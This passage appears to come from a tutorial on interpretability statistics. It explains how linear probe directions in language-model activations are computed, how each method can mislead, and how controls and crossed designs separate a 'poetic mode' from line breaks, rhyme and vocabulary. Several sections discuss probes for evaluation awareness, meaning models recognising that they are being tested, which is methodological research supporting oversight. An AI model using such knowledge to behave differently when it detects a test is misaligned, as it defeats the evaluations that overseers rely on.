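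The first poem's projection is 15 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 14.6. The other two poems get 7.4 and 8.6, and the prose passages get 8.0, 0.8 and 6.8. To find the AUROC, compare every poem with every prose passage, which makes nine pairs. The poem has the higher projection in eight of them; the exception is the second poem, whose 7.4 is below the first prose passage's 8.0. The AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. (A tie would count as half.)

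Other methods give other directions for the same six texts:

| Text | Activation | Difference of means (0.60, 0.80) | Whitened (0.06, 1.00) | Logistic regression (0.45, 0.89) | First principal component (0.99, 0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem 1 | (15, 7) | 14.6 | 7.9 | 13.0 | 15.8 |
| Poem 2 | (3, 7) | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Poem 3 | (9, 4) | 8.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Prose 1 | (12, 1) | 8.0 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 12.0 |
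| Prose 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Prose 3 | (6, 4) | 6.8 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| AUROC | | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

### How each method can mislead

The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, in proportion to how much it differs. A few very large activation values can therefore dominate it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in a Llama model. If a value of 8,000 differed by 1% between poems and prose, the difference would be 80, which is larger than any value in the Llama model.

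The whitened version divides out the variation that the two groups share:

**w** = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each group's own mean. In the example, the first number has a variance of 24 within the groups and the second a variance of 2, with no covariance between them. So **w** = (3/24, 4/2) = (0.125, 2), which points almost straight along the second number. The groups differ by 3 in the first number, but single texts differ from their own group's mean by up to 6, so that number is a poor guide. Statisticians know this method as linear discriminant analysis.

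Σ is hard to estimate in a real model. With 4,096 dimensions, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but 1,000 texts can vary within their groups in at most 998 dimensions. The estimated matrix therefore has no inverse, so researchers add a small number ε to its diagonal before inverting it. If ε is tiny, the method puts enormous weight on dimensions in which the sample happened not to vary, and any gap between the groups there may be due to chance.

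Logistic regression finds weights **w** and a constant *b* that make the observed labels as probable as possible, under the formula

P(poem | **a**) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **a** + *b*))).

Researchers usually also penalise large weights. If they don't, and the groups can be separated perfectly, the direction converges to the one with the widest gap between the groups. In the example this is (1, 2)/√5, and only the four texts nearest the gap determine it. Moving the first poem from (15, 7) to (30, 7) would not change this direction, but it would greatly change the difference of means.

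Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression can miss the direction a researcher wants. If the direction of an unrelated property is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression gives a direction tilted away from the truth direction to cancel that property, just as the earlier probe for poetic processing tilted to cancel line breaks. Whitening tilts the direction for the same reason. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two methods give the same direction when data is unlimited and both groups have the same covariance.

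Principal component analysis ignores the labels, so its leading component matches the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation. In the example, the leading component mostly follows the first number, which varies widely within both groups. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated clearly in the leading components when the statements varied in little else. But in LLaMA-2 7B, statements about which of two numbers is larger grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". For a collection of poems and essays, the leading component might reflect length, language or century.

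A sparse autoencoder already provides a set of directions, and a researcher can pick the one whose average strength differs most between poems and prose. Kantamneni and colleagues chose features this way for 113 classification tasks and trained probes on those features. When they used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, the autoencoder probes were best on only 14 tasks, and including them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. The features with the largest differences could also be irrelevant to the task. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", one of the top eight features had the description "objects and materials related to scientific experiments".

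A good score for a feature is also weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which some components were kept at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.69 on a standard test of how well single features match known concepts, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. The scores for human-readable descriptions of the features were 0.87 and 0.90 respectively. One of their dictionaries for Llama 3 8B had 131,072 directions, and among that many, some will match almost any concept fairly well.

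### Good scores from nearly unrelated directions

The methods can differ far more in a real model than in the example. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B system prompts that conflicted with the user's request, for example with one asking for JSON and the other for plain prose. They predicted which instruction the model would follow from the activation at the last token of the prompt. At its best layer, the difference of means was 81% accurate, logistic regression 92% and the whitened version 97%.

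The cosine between the difference of means and the whitened direction averaged 0.02 over layers, hardly more than two random vectors would have in 4,096 dimensions. The logistic regression direction had a cosine of 0.07 with the difference of means and 0.30 with the whitened direction.

This is surprising, since the whitened direction is just the difference of means multiplied by a matrix. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) includes a lemma that explains how it can happen. The two directions coincide only if whitening stretches **v** without turning it. Otherwise, their cosine is at least 1/κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-group variance along any direction. In the worked example, κ is 12, so the lemma guarantees a cosine of at least 0.08, and the actual value is 0.84. If some directions in a model vary thousands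 of times more than others, the guaranteed minimum is close to zero.

So a high score can't single out one direction as the poetic one. The choice among the three depends on what the direction is for, since the difference of means is a displacement and the other two are readouts.

### Why random labels can fit perfectly

A linear classifier in *d* dimensions has *d* weights and a constant, so it has *d* + 1 numbers to choose. Give each text a label *y* of 1 or −1 and require

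**w** · **a**ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ

for every text *i*. With *n* texts, this is a system of *n* linear equations in *d* + 1 unknowns. If *n* is at most *d* + 1 and the points are in general position (meaning that they have no accidental alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane), a solution exists for any labels whatever.

In two dimensions, a straight line can therefore split three points in every possible way. It can't always do this with four points. For example, if opposite corners of a square share a label, no line separates the two pairs.

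With 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, there are 1,000 equations and 4,097 unknowns. A linear classifier can therefore fit the labels with no errors even if a coin toss decides which texts are called "poem". The limit of *d* + 1 points, here 4,097, is conservative, because a linear classifier can fit exactly half of all possible labelings of 8,194 points, twice that many.

The difference of means has the same problem, even though it doesn't search for the best weights. Suppose the activations were pure noise, with a variance of 1 in each of the 4,096 dimensions, and we labelled 500 texts "poem" and 500 "prose" at random. Each text makes up 1/500 of its own group's average, which adds about 4,096/500 = 8.2 to the dot product of each "poem" with **v** and subtracts 8.2 from that of each "prose" text. The other texts contribute noise with a standard deviation of about 4. The average dot products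 of the two groups therefore differ by about 16.4, which gives an AUROC of about 0.998 even though the labels are random. Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

Either direction would score about 0.5 on new texts, so a score is evidence only if it comes from texts that were not used to compute the direction.

### New texts by new authors

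Held-out texts also have to differ enough from the texts used to compute the direction. If fifty of Shakespeare's sonnets are used to compute it and the rest to test it, a direction for Shakespeare's vocabulary could pass as a direction for poetry. Anthologies reprint the same poems, ballads repeat their refrains, and two translations of one poem are nearly the same text. A poem and its matching prose paraphrase share most of their content words. A careful split therefore keeps all the texts from each author, source or matched pair together, either in the computation set or in the test set.

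Said and colleagues similarly kept all the pairs on a topic together, with 100 pairs of messages covering 25 topics. But the three writers in each language had written about different topics, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the topic from that of the writer. The same problem would arise with poetry if every sea poem came from one poet.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The simplest check for chance is to shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure and check the score. In the experiment of Balp-Straffon and colleagues, shuffling lowered the accuracy to between 49.4% and 49.8%. A score of 60% on held-out texts with shuffled labels would suggest a leak between the training and held-out texts or a mistake in the code.

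*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for turning such checks into a p-value. If *B* is the number of repetitions under random conditions, then

p = (1 + number of repetitions that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

With *B* shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so twenty shuffles are enough to get below 0.05. Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran only three, so their p-value could not be lower than 0.25, although a gap between 97% and 50% leaves little doubt in practice.

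Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked a different question, whether a probe reads a property from the activations or learns it from the training examples. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over, and probed for parts of speech. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random part of speech and kept it everywhere. The model can't represent these made-up labels, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

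selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5 points.

The control also changed which layer looked best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points lower, perhaps because a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in 25 newer models. In the early layers, probes identified the base form of a word with 80% to 100% accuracy, but selectivity was close to zero. For grammatical endings such as plurals, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6.

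*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. The best possible strategy in the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unseen words. The task also gives each word a single fixed label, whereas in language "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The objection is fair, and it means selectivity mainly measures how much a probe gains by memorising words.

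This control does not carry over directly to poems, since a whole text rarely occurs twice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a better template. It used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Success was more common at earlier positions in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gave every activation from the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. Across 50 probes in two models, AUROC was always higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

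Controls for poetry could use the author instead of the position. Giving all of an author's texts the same random label would show how easily a probe can recognise authors. Shuffling the labels "poem" and "prose" within each author's work would show whether the probe detects more than authorship. The second control needs authors who wrote both, such as Thomas Hardy.

### Random directions and untrained networks

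Nguyen and colleagues compared their direction with random ones drawn to match its statistics. The real direction had an AUROC of 0.816 and the random ones 0.517.

The spread of AUROCs across random directions shows how unusual a candidate direction's score is. If one random direction in twenty scores above about 0.75, a score of 0.8 is much weaker evidence than it appears. The average is uninformative because it is about 0.5 for any data: if a direction scores 0.7, the opposite direction scores 0.3. Researchers often give random directions the same length as the candidate. This is essential for steering, where a longer vector changes the activations more, but it doesn't affect the AUROC, which stays the same when every projection is multiplied by the same positive number.

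Running the method on an untrained network is a harder test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, some regions appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper argues that interpretability methods can produce similar false positives, and that researchers should check for them by running the methods on networks with random weights.

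It applied this test to BERT, comparing the trained model with 100 randomised copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but not significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised the rest of the model. Probes for the location of places had an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone and still about 0.38 after all the randomised layers. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than probes on the randomised ones.

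BERT may still represent sentiment despite these results. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the average over a review still reflects which words it contains, and "awful" or "superb" may be enough to predict the sentiment. The test measures what training added to that. It would also be useful for poetry, because a random network gives the line break its own vector too, and that may be enough to identify a poem. If a poetic direction scored 0.95 in a trained model and 0.94 in random copies of it, the score would give little reason to think the direction represented poetic processing.

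The paper also lists tests that take less compute, such as applying a random rotation to the activations at one layer. This rotation would not help test a difference of means, because it leaves every projection the same.

### The best of 32 layers

LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers, and a researcher who doesn't know where to look will usually try them all. Suppose that none contains anything about poetry, and that the test set has *n*₁ = 200 poems and *n*₂ = 200 prose passages. By chance, the AUROC at one layer then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

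√((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12 *n*₁*n*₂)) = √(401 / 480,000) ≈ 0.029.

If the layers were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 0.56 on average, and the chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the true figure is lower, but nobody knows in advance by how much.

Nguyen and colleagues computed directions from six datasets at all 80 layers of their model, then picked the best layer for each dataset by its AUROC on one set of test questions. The 0.816 was measured on those same questions, so it is probably somewhat inflated, though chance alone is unlikely to produce a score that high. The random directions came only from the chosen layer, so they did not benefit from selection among 80 layers. The team also tried the direction on other datasets, which is a fairer test.

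Kantamneni and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing among methods on validation data and reporting the score on separate test data. Said and colleagues used ten topics to choose the layer and the other fifteen to evaluate it. A researcher can also include the choice in the shuffling, by computing the score at every layer for each shuffle, keeping the highest, and comparing the real best score with these. This accounts for the similarity between layers without assuming how similar they are. The same procedure works for choices between methods, ways of pooling and autoencoder features.

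### How certain is a score from 400 texts?

Suppose a direction classifies 360 of 400 held-out texts correctly, or 90%. If the texts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 93%.

But if the 400 texts come from 20 authors with 20 texts each, they aren't independent. A direction that fails on one of Emily Dickinson's poems is more likely to fail on her others. If the correlation between the outcomes for two texts by the same author is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.3, this factor is 6.7, so the 400 texts give only as much information as about 60 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.039 and the interval runs from 82% to 98%. Adding more texts by the same 20 authors could raise the equivalent number of independent texts only to about 67.

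If each of 200 poems is paired with a prose paraphrase, the sample is 200 pairs rather than 400 independent texts. A simple measure is the share of pairs in which the poem has the higher projection onto the candidate direction, with a standard error based on 200 pairs.

The bootstrap works in either case without an estimate of ρ. It draws authors (or pairs) at random with replacement, keeps all the texts of each one drawn, and recomputes the score. This is repeated perhaps 1,000 times, and the spread of the scores gives the interval. Said and colleagues resampled their fifteen test topics this way. They kept the classifier fixed, so their intervals don't include the uncertainty from the training texts.

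### What a line-break detector would pass

None of these controls removes a confound. If only the poems in the contrast set had line breaks, a direction that detected only line breaks would score 1.0 on held-out texts by new authors. Shuffling the labels would lower the score to about 0.5, and random directions would score much lower than 1.0. Choosing the layer on separate data would change nothing, and a larger sample would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Comparison with an untrained network might reveal the problem, because that network also has a vector for the line break. But a trained model also represents features computed from line breaks, such as line length, and these could make it score well above the untrained network.

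The line-break detector would also be highly selective, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far when it states that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". As Lee and colleagues point out, a statistical test can reject only the null hypothesis the researcher specified. Rejecting "the labels are random" leaves every systematic difference between the two groups as a possible explanation.

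Said and colleagues found that, in one model, the averaged activations for Yoruba gave a sentiment direction that was very reproducible at layer 2, with a cosine of 0.94 between directions from separate topics. But this direction lay along almost the same line as a direction for sentence length, with an absolute cosine of 0.997. In the experiment on conflicting instructions, a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts, without activations, was right 80% of the time. The difference of means reached 81%, which is only one point higher, although shuffled labels gave 50%.

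## How can the mode be separated from line breaks, rhyme and vocabulary?

A line-break detector can pass all of these checks because, in an ordinary collection of poems and prose, line breaks, rhyme and certain words appear wherever the poetic mode does. To separate them, researchers need texts in which only one of the four changes.

### How much of the direction is line breaks?

Suppose that the poetic mode adds (2, 0) to an activation and line breaks add (0, 6). Ordinary poems have both and ordinary prose has neither, so the difference between their mean activations is (2, 6). This vector has length √40, or about 6.3, so its cosine with the mode's direction is 2/6.3, or about 0.32, and its cosine with the line-break direction is 6/6.3, or about 0.95.

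This direction separates ordinary poems from ordinary prose perfectly, and a poem's projection is 6.3 higher. But the projection of a poem printed as a paragraph is only 0.6 higher than that of ordinary prose, while the projection of a news report cut into lines is 5.7 higher.

Adding a few poems without line breaks and a little prose with them to the collection hardly helps. If a share *p* of the poems and a share *r* of the prose have line breaks, the difference of means is (2, 6(*p* − *r*)). With shares of 90% and 10%, this is (2, 4.8), and its cosine with the mode is only 0.38.

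The standard solution is a crossed design, with texts in all four combinations of mode and layout. If ordinary prose has the average activation (1, 1), the four averages are:

| | Printed in lines | Printed as a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Poem | (3, 7) | (3, 1) |
| Prose | (1, 7) | (1, 1) |

Writing μ for the average in a cell, the main effect of each property is its effect averaged over both values of the other:

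mode = ½[μ(poem, lines) − μ(prose, lines)] + ½[μ(poem, paragraph) − μ(prose, paragraph)] = (2, 0)

layout = ½[μ(poem, lines) − μ(poem, paragraph)] + ½[μ(prose, lines) − μ(prose, paragraph)] = (0, 6)

Each cell's average must get equal weight, even if the cells contain different numbers of texts. Pooling all the poems and all the prose would bring the imbalance back.

The interaction measures whether the mode's effect depends on the layout:

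interaction = [μ(poem, lines) − μ(prose, lines)] − [μ(poem, paragraph) − μ(prose, paragraph)]

It is zero here. But suppose that the model recognises poems more readily when they are in lines, so that the mode adds 3 to a poem in lines and 1 to a poem in a paragraph. The poem cells are then (4, 7) and (2, 1). The main effect of the mode is still (2, 0), although no poem shows an effect of exactly that size, and the interaction is (2, 0). The main effect of layout becomes (1, 6), which includes some of the mode, because line breaks now strengthen it. (If form is part of what makes a poem, we should expect this kind of overlap.)

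The cell labels describe the texts, but the model may not process a text as its label suggests. If cutting prose into lines activated the poetic mode at half strength, the estimated effect would shrink from (2, 0) to (1.5, 0), which has the right direction but makes the mode look weaker than it is.

Crossing rhyme and vocabulary as well would give 16 cells, and some would be almost impossible to fill. For example, few people write rhyming paragraphs in plain words about ordinary subjects. A more practical plan is to cross the mode with one confound at a time, though this could miss effects that appear only when several confounds occur together.

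### Is the model being tested, or does the prompt look like a test?

The closest full example of this design concerns the difference between tests and real use, which Nguyen and colleagues also studied. Test questions usually have a distinctive format, such as multiple choice, so purpose is confounded with format, just as poetry is confounded with layout.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B test questions and ordinary requests, with some of each in test format and some in casual format. The ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote some of them in test format. The standard probe was trained only on test questions in test format and ordinary requests in casual format. The crossed probe was trained on all four combinations.

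| Purpose and format | Source | Standard probe: labelled "test" | Crossed probe: labelled "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, test format | Three standard benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary request, test format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary request, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results are for layer 24, but the standard probe's error on rewritten requests was between 94.3% and 94.6% at every layer reported. Length doesn't explain the error, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two groups used for training. Formal language doesn't explain it either, because when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in an academic tone without the test format, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests.

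The standard probe's output followed the format in all four cells, even if some of its labels were arguably right. One could argue that a request rewritten as a question with four options really is a test question, and some readers would call a news report cut into lines a found poem.

The success of the crossed probe is harder to interpret. All the texts labelled as tests came from benchmarks, and all the others came from ShareGPT. The casual tests were opening lines of MuTual dialogues, which were shorter than the other texts, so a probe could get them right by recognising short lines of scripted dialogue. It could also recognise DeepSeek-V3's style in the rewritten requests, since that model wrote every text in that cell and none in the others. Testing on the held-out texts couldn't reveal either shortcut, because they came from the same sources.

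Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from two collections that researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe labelled any as tests. Ordinary users could send such requests too, so the result isn't decisive, but it gives no sign that the crossed probe had learned a general concept of being tested.

Much of a probe's score can come from learning which source a text came from. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to estimate language learners' proficiency from essays in nine collections. They measured agreement with the official levels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out essays from the same collections, average agreement was 0.587, 0.141 above a baseline that used only text length, sentence length and word length. When they held out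 a whole collection, the average fell to 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline. Nonlinear probes had the same problem.

If the poems in a contrast set come from one website and the prose from another, a "poetic" direction could easily represent the website instead. Making a version of each source text for all four cells avoids this.

### Rewriting the same text

Four versions of one poem could fill the four cells: the original in lines, the original as a paragraph, a prose paraphrase as a paragraph, and the paraphrase cut into lines. Prose originals also need four versions, with the original and a poetic rewrite each set as a paragraph and in lines.

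A short script can change the layout. It should cut the prose into lines about as long as the poem's. When it joins lines of verse into a paragraph, it should also lowercase words that were capitalized only because they began a line. Otherwise, capitals in the middle of sentences would mark the paragraphs that used to be verse.

Small substitutions can isolate rhyme. Consider this couplet:

> The harbour lamps went out at ten,
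> And no one lit them up again.

Changing "again" to "that night" breaks the rhyme but keeps the metre and almost all of the meaning. Any substitution could change the activations, so the experiment also needs one that keeps the rhyme, such as changing "lamps" to "lights". Subtracting the change in activations after the second substitution from the change after the first gives the effect of losing the rhyme. This removes an average effect of editing, but other differences between the words can still affect the result, because no two words differ only in rhyme.

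Turning verse into prose is harder to automate and usually requires a language model, which has its own habits. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that different models share some of these habits and that other models can learn them.

In one experiment, researchers trained copies of a small model to find reworded versions of mathematics problems, using a benchmark that a language model had reworded. Training on pairs made and checked with algebra software gave 17.1% accuracy. Replacing one side of those pairs with rewrites by a different language model, under a prompt unrelated to the benchmark, raised this to 46.9%. Paraphrases made by machine translation into another language and back added less than two percentage points. The gain didn't reflect a better general ability to match problems, since the untrained model did best on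 problems that people had published in two languages.

If people wrote all the poems in a contrast set and a language model wrote all the prose, the difference of means could largely be a direction for machine-written text. Rewriting in both directions, poems into prose and prose into poems, reduces this risk because half of each group is then machine-written. If machine authorship adds the same vector to verse and to prose, it cancels out. The vectors probably differ somewhat, because models asked for poems tend to write rhyming quatrains, as Walsh and colleagues found, and have different habits in prose. Having a model rewrite verse as prose and then turn that prose back into verse would at least allow a comparison in which a model wrote both versions.

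Rewriting can also introduce errors that affect the results more than style does. Some of DeepSeek-V3's test-format rewrites included answers to the questions. The standard probe labelled only 55–70% of the rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. In a poetry experiment, a phrase such as "Here is the prose version" could distort the results in a similar way.

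Human-written pairs are a useful check on a direction computed from machine rewrites. For example, Alexander Pope translated Homer's *Iliad* into rhyming couplets, and Samuel Butler translated it into prose. The translations also differ in period and vocabulary, so they would make a poor training set. But the direction should give Pope's version a higher score than Butler's, even after a script formats both as paragraphs.

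### Identical words under different labels

Running the same text under two framing labels, such as "This is a poem" and "This is a recipe", removes all confounds in the text. Line breaks, rhymes, subject and author are the same in both runs, so any difference in the activations must come from the label.

When the texts are identical, this cancellation works so well that the choice of texts hardly matters. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, put identical tasks after prompts that announced a test and prompts that suggested ordinary use. The direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from all of them. In another team's contrast set, where the wording of the items varied, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.14.

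But the label can dominate the direction. Noël averaged activations over the whole prompt, including the label, whose tokens differ between conditions. A poetry experiment should use only the activations on the shared passage's tokens. The labels should also have the same number of tokens, so that each word of the passage has the same position in both runs.

Even then, attention can carry information from the word "poem" into the whole passage, which was also the problem with introducing a shopping list as a poem. Directions computed from different framing labels can disagree, which suggests that the wording affects the direction. The solution is to use labels that mention poetry without saying that the passage is a poem.

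| Label | Poem announced? | Word "poem" comes |
|---|---|---|
| This is a poem, not a recipe. | Yes | First |
| This is not a recipe but a poem. | Yes | Last |
| This is a recipe, not a poem. | No | Last |
| This is not a poem but a recipe. | No | First |

All four labels contain both "poem" and "recipe". Subtracting the average activations for the two that identify the text as a recipe from the average for the two that identify it as a poem cancels the effects of the words' presence and order. If the difference vanishes with these labels but was large with "This is a poem" and "This is a recipe", the earlier direction probably came from the word "poem".

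Models sometimes handle "not" badly, so a model might treat a text as poetry after any of these four labels. A positive result would still need support from the model's predictions, since the model may only have stored that someone called the text a poem.

The passage should be ambiguous so that the label can have an effect. Short descriptive fragments that could come from either a notebook or a prose poem would work better than a sonnet or a recipe.

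### What can the words alone predict?

A classifier that uses only the text shows how well the classes in a test set can be separated without the model's activations. Noël ran one on the 400 prompts that several groups, including Nguyen and colleagues, had used to evaluate directions for test awareness. Word counts separated the tests from the real requests with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. The tests were multiple-choice questions, so words such as "choice" identified them, while the real requests more often contained "write" and "me".

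Word counts therefore beat the 0.816 of Nguyen and colleagues, but the comparison isn't fair because the word-count classifier learned from labelled prompts in this set, while their direction came from other data. The result does show that a direction could score well on these prompts without representing anything about testing. Noël also built directions that should carry no such information, by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. At the best layer, the scores of these directions were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published scores, across four models and two versions of the prompt.

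A later claim about the same prompts has the same problem. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that models could barely recognise tests in Devbunova's crossed prompts, with a best AUROC of 0.622. But on rewritten versions of the 400 prompts, probes of the models' activations still had an AUROC of at least 0.98, even where the rewriting had sharply lowered a model's own accuracy. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the models have an internal representation of being tested that does not depend on format. The probes may instead have picked up words or question types that survived the rewriting. Running word counts on the rewritten prompts would help decide between these explanations.

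If a classifier that uses only word counts scores highly, the test set can't distinguish a poetic mode from a vocabulary detector. The model may still have the concept. It would have to recognise a poem from its words, so we should expect some words to identify poems. To distinguish the two, the test needs items that a classifier would get wrong if it relied on vocabulary alone.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built such items for a different task. They trained probes to predict whether a request to an AI assistant needs outside information, whether it involves any processing, and whether it changes something in the world. On 920 ordinary requests, probes of four models got all three right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. Three baselines given only the text got 83.3% to 86.0%, using word counts, n-grams (short sequences of words or characters) and sentence embeddings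 from a separate model.

They then wrote 220 requests with a misleading cue. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which sounds like something to look up, but also gives the number that the user asks for. The probes of Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified the property that each request was designed to disguise 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for each baseline. The gap was much larger than on ordinary requests, which is good evidence that the probes used more than surface wording.

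The cues still affected the probes, though. Accuracy fell from 97% to 73% on whether a request needs outside information, and from 97% to 67% on whether it involves processing. The baselines were also fairly easy to beat, because an 8-billion-parameter model encodes text better than word counts or a small embedding model do. Probes on its activations might therefore score higher by capturing subtler properties of the wording.

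Misleading items for poetry could include a sonnet about tax law in modern English, printed as a paragraph, and a plumber's invoice set in short lines and containing the words "heart", "silver" and "moon". The baselines should be trained on the same texts as the direction, and their inputs should include the line breaks. If the baselines classify the ordinary texts perfectly but fail on the misleading ones, and the direction still classifies those correctly, simple cues of layout and vocabulary can't explain the result.

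### Do words fade in deeper layers?

If deeper layers represented meaning rather than wording, vocabulary would not be a problem there. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this in several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Each item had a sentence, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that reused most of the sentence's words but changed its meaning. A layer passed if its representations of the sentence and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to that of the distractor.

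Failures occurred at every depth but were less common in later layers. They persisted even in models trained specifically to measure similarity of meaning. These models handled a changed name almost perfectly but still struggled when the distractor changed only a colour, a size or who did what to whom.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the word at each position. Accuracy was high in the early layers, fell to its lowest around the middle, and partly recovered later. Failures caused by shared wording were also most common in the middle layers. So word choice can strongly affect the activations even where a probe has trouble identifying individual words.

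This matters because the middle layers are the natural place to look for a poetic direction. The test compares whole activations, so a single direction could still be independent of vocabulary even if most of the activation isn't. But researchers can't assume a direction is independent of vocabulary just because it comes from a deep layer. Rizwan and colleagues recommend control texts that share words but differ in meaning. For poetry, that could mean comparing a poem with a note or an advertisement that reuses most of its words.

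### Erasing layout and vocabulary first

The last remedy is to change the activations instead of the texts. Researchers estimate the directions of the confounds, remove them from every activation, and then look for a poetic direction in what remains.

*LEACE* (2023) shows how to remove the information a linear classifier could use to detect a property such as rhyme, while changing the activations as little as possible. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a property, under the usual measures of error, exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear score's average over a class equals the score of the class's average activation, so classes with the same average activation also have the same average score.

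For a yes-or-no property such as line breaks, let **z** be the average activation of texts with line breaks minus the average of texts without them. Let μ be the average over all texts and Σ their covariance matrix. The formula then reduces to

r(**a**) = **a** − **z** × [**z** · Σ⁻¹(**a** − μ)] / [**z** · Σ⁻¹**z**].

The fraction estimates how much of **z** the activation contains, after whitening, and the formula subtracts that amount.

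This works badly if **z** contains some of the mode. In the simple example, half the texts are poems and half are prose, and 90% of the poems and 10% of the prose have line breaks. Poems therefore make up 90% of the texts with line breaks and 10% of those without. The difference between the means of these two groups is **z** = (0.8 × 2, 6) = (1.6, 6).

Erasing **z** leaves only one usable number per activation, which is proportional to the first entry minus 0.27 times the second. Relative to prose in a paragraph, the four kinds of text now score:

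- Prose in a paragraph: 0
- Poem in a paragraph: 2
- Poem in lines: 0.4
- Prose in lines: −1.6

After the erasure, texts with and without line breaks have the same average score, as the theorem guarantees (both average 0.2). But the gap between an ordinary poem and ordinary prose has fallen from 2 to 0.4, and adding line breaks to a poem still changes its score, from 2 to 0.4.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this dilemma is unavoidable when the wanted and unwanted properties are associated. If an eraser equalises the averages over the whole collection, it must either remove all linear information about the wanted property or leave the unwanted one detectable within at least one group. Their formula for the covariance between activations and the unwanted property shows why. In terms of poetry it is

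Cov(**a**, lines) = C + *q*(1 − *q*)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where C is the average of the covariances within poems and within prose, weighted by their shares of the collection. The share of poems is *q*, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of poems and prose that have line breaks. The last factor, μ₁ − μ₀, is the difference of means between poems and prose. The more closely line breaks follow poetry, the more of this difference the eraser removes. In the example the two terms are (0, 0.54) and (0.4, 0.96), which add up to (0.4, 1.5), a quarter of **z**.

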